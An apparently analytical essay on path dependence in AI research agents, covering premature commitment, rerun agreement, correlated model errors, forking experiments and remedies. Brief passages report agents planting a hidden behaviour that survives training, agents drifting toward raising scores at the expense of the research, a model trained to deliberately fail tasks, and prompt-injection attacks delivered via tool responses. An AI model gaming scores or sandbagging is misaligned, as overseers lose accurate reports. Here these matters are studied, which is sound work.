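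These agents all had a score to raise, but those in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The researchers took the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. One or two of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

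In pilot runs, the agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers added a rule that an agent could not start writing until it had explored for 48 hours, unless a second AI agent judged the exploration sufficient. The rule didn't work. For a question about the personas that language models adopt, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without testing the others.

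The second question was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline but never resumed the search. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

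The agents went wrong in how they rejected ideas, not in their opening ideas, which the reviewers said resembled their own first approaches. The agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the result was weak, and moved on to something less ambitious, much like the player of the two-armed bandit. An agent that works this way will tend to end with its least interesting idea, even if the first one was right.

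The agents didn't reopen the question in response to later criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They often used subagents with an empty context for other purposes, but rarely asked one to start again. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the software imposed the fresh start.

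Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found most of the same weaknesses in the resulting paper. But by their description, this agent spent most of its budget moving from one hypothesis to another, began to scale up a candidate only near the end, and ran out of money after just over two days. Two agents can therefore produce similarly weak papers even when only one of them commits too early.

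The researchers disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment, or "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent becomes trapped in a view it has already adopted. Of these, only lock-in is a form of path dependence. An agent that had run out of ideas would probably have finished in much the same place whatever it had tried first. The study's design also made a negative result more likely, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed.

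Starting the same agent from different beliefs tests the effect of the starting point more directly. In *DeepRewind* (2026), researchers ranked five competing hypotheses by plausibility and had a literature-research agent using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, begin with the least plausible. Later evidence invalidated 46.4% of the conclusions the agent accepted, a sharp rise. A control program that blocked risky conclusions and undid those contradicted by new evidence lowered the figure by about 26 percentage points. As with the late jump in the packing task, the agent could recover much of the loss when something outside it made it reconsider.

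Late exploration also seems to go with better results. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, analyzed the logs of 119 existing runs on tasks such as chip design and training language models. On nine of the ten tasks they could compare, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. This doesn't prove that late ideas caused the better scores, because a more capable agent might both have more ideas and score higher. But it seems unlikely that the first few choices had already settled the outcome.

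### Is it the agent or the workflow?

An agent may stay with its first approach because of its own tendencies or because the procedure around it allows no other. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* is the most detailed attempt to separate these causes. Safdar and Saadeldin had one agent improve an unusual image-recognition model through about 100 experiments over ten weeks.

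The first change that the agent kept produced 79.5% of the total gain on the first benchmark, mostly because the easiest improvement came first. The agent added a standard component that the starting model lacked, and another run would probably have added it eventually. A large early gain like this doesn't show that the early choice influenced what the agent tried afterwards.

The agent's later proposals are better evidence. In the second and third phases, every hypothesis extended the current best design, and the agent never went back to a branch it had discarded, even when progress stopped for long periods. The written brief listed several directions that the agent never pursued on its own initiative, including combining several models and training the model to imitate a larger one.

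Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the workflow, in which the agent changed one thing at a time, kept the change if the score rose, and otherwise reversed it. The agent therefore could not develop two designs side by side or combine two ideas that had each failed alone. Any agent following this rule would appear to cling to its latest success. When the researchers gave the same model access to scientific literature and more freedom to edit code, the share of its hypotheses that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%. They also rewrote the instructions at the same time, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

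Some of the caution seems to come from the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent made several safe proposals in a row, even when the instructions allowed another bold one. Near the end of the project, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" but then proposed another small variation on the current design.

People could redirect the agent, though. Before the last phase, Safdar and Saadeldin gave it five example directions, some of which overlapped with directions it had ignored in the original brief, and it tried versions of all five. The agent had also carried settings from a small dataset to a larger one without checking them. Removing one form of regularization, which guards against overfitting, had raised accuracy by 0.46 percentage points on the small dataset but lowered it by 0.60 points on the larger one. The agent corrected this after the researchers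 told it to retune.

The researchers drew the division between agent and workflow from their own judgement of a single run. They say they don't know how much a second run would have differed, and propose testing several workflows on the same problem.

### Reruns that agree

In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) found more agreement among the final results of AI-run research projects than we would expect if early chance events largely determined their course. Their agents built systems that match reports of telecom faults with documents describing the solution, and the score was the share of reports for which the system's first choice was correct. The eight campaigns differed in the model used, whether one agent or a team did the work, and whether the agents received a description of the methods in the best human-built system. Four campaigns,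 using three different models, finished between 0.32 and 0.34. The other four finished between 0.20 and 0.27.

Min and colleagues conclude that none of the three factors had much effect on the best score. Their results also fit a different explanation, in which the starting point mattered a great deal. All four high-scoring campaigns used a single agent, and the single agents started from a language model called MPNet. The three teams started from another model, MiniLM, and all finished in the lower group. Agents rarely replaced their starting model, so the similar scores could come from a shared first choice that people had made for them. Teams and single agents also differed in other ways, so these eight campaigns can't show which explanation is right.

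The human-built system scored 0.38 with the help of techniques such as re-ranking, in which a second model reorders the first model's results. No agent in any of the campaigns tried re-ranking, generating extra training data or combining several models, even in the three campaigns whose instructions described these techniques. The workflow may be part of the reason, because the single agents received a list of preset options and mostly switched between them instead of writing new code.

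The AI safety organization Arcadia Impact saw even closer agreement when it repeated two automated alignment projects in 2026. Each project used a small group of Claude agents that shared their findings and competed for a score. In the first, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and used those to improve their methods. When the researchers repeated the project with one fewer agent, the new group also invented harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

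The second project was to find evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. Arcadia repeated it with a different Claude model, a longer time limit and a different number of agents. Both groups of agents calculated Claude's share of the code changes to Inspect, a framework for evaluating AI models, and made that figure their main evidence, though nobody had suggested this. Both groups also drifted toward raising their scores at the expense of the research.

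Such an unusual coincidence is unlikely to be chance. The two models come from the same company and presumably share many habits, so they may both favor that kind of evidence. But the instructions also fixed the conclusion in advance, and a public record of code changes is one of the few places where an agent can easily count Claude's contributions. A person with the same assignment might have looked there too.

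### What agreement between reruns can show

Repeating a project shows how much its outcomes vary, but when the runs agree, the reason is much harder to determine. The evidence may clearly point one way, or the model may lean that way every time. Another run of the same model in the same workflow will usually agree with the earlier ones in either case.

In the invented example, two independent runs of an even-handed adviser would make the same first recommendation 50% of the time (0.5² + 0.5²). With the adviser's five-point lean, they would agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), a difference too small to notice in any realistic number of reruns. If the adviser recommended an ability test 95% of the time, two runs would agree 90.5% of the time, and the team might take this consistency as a sign that the recommendation was sound.

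Counting how often the adviser chooses ability is more informative than counting how often two runs agree, because it shows which option the adviser favors. But the team would still need to know how often an unbiased adviser would choose ability. In the example, that rate is 50% by assumption, whereas in real research people usually disagree about it.

Agents can also agree because they all fail in the same way. Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic puzzles of increasing size and ran each model many times. The results varied most when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver, and hardly at all when every run succeeded or every run failed. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a small model failed 31 of 50 airline customer-service tasks on every run. Its actions on those tasks were about as similar from run to run as on the tasks it solved only some of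 the time. In Mehta's experiment too, consistent behavior went with a wrong answer in 52 of 61 cases on the questions the models most often failed.

Some evidence suggests that models have stable research habits, which reruns would share. Shi and colleagues scored six habits, including whether an agent refines an idea or tries new ones, and whether it changes direction after a bad result. For the typical habit, the choice of model accounted for 43% of the variation between runs and the task for only 7%. Zhong and colleagues saw similar differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 kept checking results and launching new experiments throughout its 12 hours, while Codex, running GPT-5.4, committed early to one long script and waited for it to finish. Persisting with an idea may be the right policy for some problems, so a habit isn't necessarily a bias, but running Codex ten times would still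 mostly show what Codex tends to do.

Comparing different models can expose a habit specific to one of them, but it would not have exposed the omission in the telecom study, where models from three developers all left out the same techniques. The researchers noticed because people had already built a system that used those techniques. No such system exists in a new field, which is one reason to run experiments that impose each option at a decision point and follow what happens after each.

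The evidence on scatter is also limited. Of these long research projects, only Cai and colleagues' tasks include many runs with an identical setup, typically eight single runs per task, and those tasks are all scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues report five runs on two questions, counting the pilots, and Safdar and Saadeldin report one run. The eight telecom campaigns each had a different setup, and Arcadia changed something in both of its reruns. For projects without a reliable score, nobody yet knows how much two identical runs would differ, or how much of what they have in common is tilt.

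## How can a research team measure path dependence and reduce it?

Records of finished projects don't reliably show what a choice caused, because a promising result affects both what a team does next and how the project ends. Suppose 200 teams like the invented one begin with an ability test, and half of them get a clear result. After a clear result, 80% of teams keep testing ability, and after an unclear one, 20% do. Teams with a clear first result reach the right diagnosis 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time, regardless of what they test next. Of the 100 teams that keep testing ability, 72 end up right, compared with 48 of the 100 that switch. The records would show a 24-point advantage for continuing to test ability, even though that choice has no effect.

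Anyone who knew how clear each first result was could compare cases with equally clear first results, and the gap would disappear. But an archive rarely contains everything that influenced a decision, and the way people assembled it can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 24,000 runs from a benchmark that tries to trick agents into unsafe actions. In 84.6% of the tasks they could classify, the attack was delivered through the response of an outside service. That route accounted for almost the same share, 84.9%, of the successful attacks they could classify, so the high figure doesn't show that the route is more dangerous.

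### Forcing the choice

A research team can test for path dependence directly by copying the whole project at a decision point, assigning half the copies to each of two options, letting them all finish, and comparing the final results. Because the team assigns the options, how promising each one looked doesn't bias the comparison. Repeating the test at an early decision point and a late one shows which decision has more influence on the results.

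The hypothetical team needs to score the conclusion each investigation reaches, but it doesn't know the true cause of a real model's failure. It could instead study the copy it trained to deliberately fail difficult tasks. Some research agents would start investigating that model by trying easier tasks, and others by trying new instructions. The team would then count how many agents in each group discover that the model is holding back.

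An agent is easier to copy when saved files contain nearly everything its next decision depends on. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way. One model reads the project's record and writes a work order for the next investigation, then a new agent carries it out and saves its files and notes. Both start again with empty contexts for the next work order, so the point between two work orders is a natural place to make copies.

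Even so, a copy can differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so the copies all had the same tool failures, but not the ones in the original run. Saving that position fixed the problem. The experiment didn't use a language model, and the final outcomes were the same anyway, so the harm to a real test is unknown. A team should at least check some copies against the original, and then give each copy its own random draws after the fork, because otherwise the same chance events may affect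 every copy.

An agent may succeed when a failed run is restarted, even without help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) corrects for this by replaying the agent's original action from the same point and subtracting its success rate from the rate with a replacement action. The study used 62 failed runs on simulated office tasks, selected because the agents seldom recovered unaided. Replaying the original action led to success only 3.5% of the time on average. When other models could replace one action anywhere in the run, the best of them raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. When a strong model had to intervene at the last step, its gain fell by 17.1 points, so some failures could no longer be repaired by then.

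A related method has the agent make a decision again instead of assigning it an option. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains how this can mislead. When the agent remakes decision one, it also remakes decisions two to ten. If decision six ruined the project, a new decision one will appear to rescue it, because the agent also remakes decision six. Comparing two assigned options avoids this error, since the agent remakes the later decisions in both groups.

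A team can test the advice as well as the choice. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) runs a similar test on search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents an agent saw at one step, replays the run from there, and repeats this for every document and step. The invented team could likewise delete the adviser's opening recommendation from the context. But if it does this at decision four, the test generator that the recommendation led to will still be there. Such inherited work can matter a lot. In ChainSWE, an experiment cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, coding agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when each bug came with a correct version of the earlier code, and 36.5% when they had to build on the code they inherited.

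### How many runs does the test need?

A team can learn almost nothing about a choice's effect from one pair of agent copies that chose differently. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives an example in which an agent that opened a test file fixed a bug, while a copy that opened the documentation failed, and warns that such a pair doesn't establish what the choice caused. Even if both options had a 50% chance of success, one copy would succeed and the other fail half of the time.

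Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the success rates under the two options, and *p̄* their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, the team needs this many runs per option:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Distinguishing a 70% success rate from 50% takes about 93 runs per option (*n*), or 186 for one fork. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 1,565 per option. To compare two forks and show that an early choice changes the success rate by 20 points and a late one by only 10, the team would need about 750 runs per option at each fork, or 3,000 in all.

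Coding agents can do this many short runs. Shen and colleagues made about 330 continuations for each failed run they studied. But Kirgis and colleagues gave each research project a $3,000 budget, and at that budget, testing a single opening choice with 186 runs would cost up to $558,000. Forking a project later costs less because less of it remains to run.

A team needs far fewer project runs if it measures how strongly the adviser favors an option separately from the effect of choosing that option. If starting with ability changes the chance of a correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points, an adviser that makes this start 5 points more likely changes that chance by one point (0.05 × 0.20). Detecting a one-point change by comparing projects with and without the adviser would take about 39,000 projects in each group. The team can instead ask the adviser for its opening recommendation about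 780 times, which is enough to tell 55% from 50%, and use the 186 runs to measure the effect of the choice. This method assumes that the adviser affects the project only through the option it recommends, so it would miss any influence on how the team interprets the results.

### Finding a tilt that models share

To judge whether an adviser's repeated recommendations are biased, a team needs other answers to compare them with. It can give the same choice, with the options in shuffled order, to other models and to people who have not seen the AI's suggestion. Seeing the suggestion first could bias people's answers, since Glickman and Sharot found that people can absorb an algorithm's bias without realizing how much it has influenced them.

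Other models are cheaper to consult than people, but their errors are often similar. If every pair of advisers has errors with correlation ρ, averaging *N* of them reduces error only as much as averaging *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent advisers would. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The table applies the formula to these figures.

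| Advisers | Correlation of errors | Three are worth | Ten are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model, asked repeatedly | 0.906 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Different small models | 0.591 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Models from three large developers | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. In that study, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from a different model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it was checking. The most useful pairing was a model that hesitated to give a verdict and one that gave verdicts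 readily.

Some pairs of models make better checks than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how much better a compression program did on two models' texts together than separately. The pairs whose writing had the least structure in common agreed less on wrong answers in other tests. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs. A second model can also find things the first missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews of the same work had 52.2% of their findings in common when one model wrote both, and 37–46% when different models did.

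Those tests mostly have right answers, while a research fork may not. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had five models generate 219,655 research ideas using five agent designs. The average distance in meaning between ideas in the same research area was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers. Between ideas from different models it was 0.570, so switching models closed only part of the gap. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents had to find a way for a model to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and in more than 20 runs they proposed the same basic method under different names.

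The team should compare methods as well as directions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), the agents' proposals covered the research directions that people later pursued but matched almost none of the approaches those people used. A survey with only the question "ability or effort?" would miss a bias in how the adviser tests ability.

Agents don't always narrow the options. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the data that 73 human teams had used to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Across 20 runs per agent, Codex's methods varied about as much as the human teams' did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses as Codex. But the study fixed the question and the data, so the agents could not narrow those.

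If people and models disagree about a fork, either group may be biased, because people can share habits too, like the chemists who kept using popular amines. The team can use the comparison to choose which forks to put through the expensive test.

### Remedies that researchers have tried with agents

A small pilot experiment can keep a team from committing to a direction just because the adviser recommended it. In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks each proposed direction against lessons from earlier experiments in the same project. If those lessons aren't enough to decide whether to pursue it, the agent runs a pilot of at most two minutes. On 25 machine-learning topics, the system scored 0.674 out of 1, compared with 0.565 without pilots and 0.596 for the best rival system. It also used 11.4% fewer tokens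 than that rival, including the tokens used for pilots.

The score covers the code, whether it ran, and whether the conclusions followed from the results, but not whether a neglected direction would have been better. Pilots can also introduce a bias toward ideas that work quickly and at small scale. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, training on blended images lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points for a small model on an easy dataset but raised it by 0.77 for a larger model on a harder one, so a pilot with the small model would have rejected the technique.

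Wei and colleagues also found that removing the stored lessons lowered the score to 0.506, a larger drop than removing the pilots caused. A team that discards its history to escape an early preference may therefore lose more than it gains. Cai and colleagues' branching method avoids some of this loss by clearing the conversation but keeping the files.

Before an experiment, a team can write down which result will lead to which next step. For example, if new instructions raise the score by five points or more, the next experiment will measure effort. This gives the adviser less room to influence how the team interprets the result. Writing the rule takes minutes, but following it could make the team miss an unplanned discovery, so the team should allow exceptions and record the reason for each.

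The immigration study shows why a person or a separate program should apply the rule. With neutral instructions, 10% of Claude Code's runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When Alizadeh and colleagues told it to look for supporting results, 90% of runs reached that conclusion, although the estimates hardly changed. Claude Code mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict instead of loosening it. Even with neutral instructions, it planned about 20 analyses per run on average but carried out about 53. The experiment tested verdicts on one dataset, so it is only indirect evidence about rules for choosing the next experiment.

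**Checks from outside the agent.** In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a program outside the agent could keep it from stopping. In one run, the program made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The agent then kept its original design, but had a better reason for choosing it. Early restarts and instructions to seek counter-evidence have also helped some agents, though those instructions made one model less accurate.

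### Remedies that are still mainly proposals

The geologist T. C. Chamberlin argued in 1890 that researchers with a single explanation become attached to it, and that they should keep several working hypotheses instead. The invented team would write "ability", "effort" and perhaps "faulty tests" in its plan before the first decision. Listing hypotheses is easy, but continuing to test each one uses up experiments. Agents may also ignore the list. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues planned to explore three methods and tested only the first, so each hypothesis probably needs its own reserved experiments.

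In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt recommended choosing experiments whose possible results would each rule out at least one explanation. If the model is equally likely to fail long plans whether it lacks ability or effort, a planning test can't show which it lacks. Suppose new instructions would raise the score with probability 70% if effort is the problem and 10% if ability is. A rise would then multiply the odds that effort is the problem by seven, and no rise would multiply the odds that ability is the problem by three. The team learns something either way, even if the adviser's first suggestion was biased. But such an experiment may take longer to build than another ability test, and it can only distinguish between explanations someone has thought of.

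Logging rejected options makes it possible to go back to them. The agent in the architecture project recorded every hypothesis it tried, including the failures, and Safdar and Saadeldin report that its decisions got worse when they briefly dropped the fixed format for these records. But the agent never returned to a branch it had discarded. The log would be more useful for detecting whether earlier choices skewed later ones if it also included options the agent considered but never tried.

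When two options look about equally good, the team can toss a coin. This replaces the adviser's 55–45 split with an even one, so the choices vary randomly instead of leaning toward one option. Such near-ties may be common, since *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* found that almost every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline. Tossing a coin also gives the team evidence about the effect of the choice without any extra runs. After 186 tosses at comparable forks, the team would have as much data as the forced-choice test. But an adviser that writes the shortlist can still leave out an option before the toss.

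A team can also schedule a return to an early decision point, whether or not the project seems to be in trouble. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest reserving some experiments for earlier branches or for combinations of ideas that failed alone, and retesting the main findings whenever the project's scale changes. They present these as hypotheses based on one run. The main drawback is that each return uses an experiment that could have extended the current best result.

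### Which decisions should the team review?

Independent review takes time, so suppose the team can review only two of its ten decisions, and that review removes all the tilt from a decision. If the adviser adds the same tilt every time, the team can calculate the benefit of review from the weights in the chain model.

| Persistence | Lean at decision ten removed by reviewing first two | By reviewing last two | Total lean across all ten experiments removed by reviewing first two | By reviewing last two |
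|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 36% | 8% | 44% | 3% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 40% | 27% | 9% |

The best time to review depends on persistence if the team cares most about its latest choice, but early review does better in all three cases if the team cares about the evidence it collects along the way. A team that doesn't know its persistence can hedge by reviewing the first and last decisions, which removes 24%, 20% or 25% of the lean at decision ten, depending on the case.

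Returning to an earlier fork can remove more lean than reviewing decisions one at a time. If, after decision five, the team returned to its first fork and cleared all the lean it had built up, the lean at decision ten would be 71% lower with a persistence of 1.2 and 25% lower with 0.8. Real reviews will remove less, because reviewers have tilts too.

Reviewing a decision in advance also differs from diagnosing it afterwards. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs in progress and replace an action if they expected trouble. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best at repairing failures after seeing the whole run, but the worst of the five at intervening during a run. It scored 14.5 points lower when intervening than when repairing the same runs afterwards. A laboratory should test a reviewer in the role it will have.

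### Relying on AI advice in stages

This is a reason for alignment researchers to let an AI adviser first influence decisions they can check and undo. At the start, researchers could record their own choice at each fork before seeing the adviser's, which would show where the two differ. The adviser could then choose between experiments that take a day and leave other options open. It would help choose opening questions only after forced-choice tests on problems with planted answers had shown how much its preferences affect the diagnosis.

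Conceptual work should come last. Persistence is probably higher there because feedback is weak, and early review is most useful when persistence is high. There is also often no agreed score for a forced-choice test. Several people who have not seen the AI's suggestion could each choose the opening question independently. This would be slow, and their choices might be no better than the AI's, but they would be less likely to share its particular bias.

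A team may be able to switch the adviser off and still be unable to reverse its reliance on it. For example, a team might stop using the adviser after decision five, with a lean of ten points. If persistence is 0.8, the lean falls to about three points by decision ten without further action. If persistence is 1.2, the lean grows to about 25 points because the project's own tools and records keep steering decisions the same way. In that case, the team would have to go back to a copy saved before the lean developed, which it can do only if it has kept enough money and time to run the other branch.
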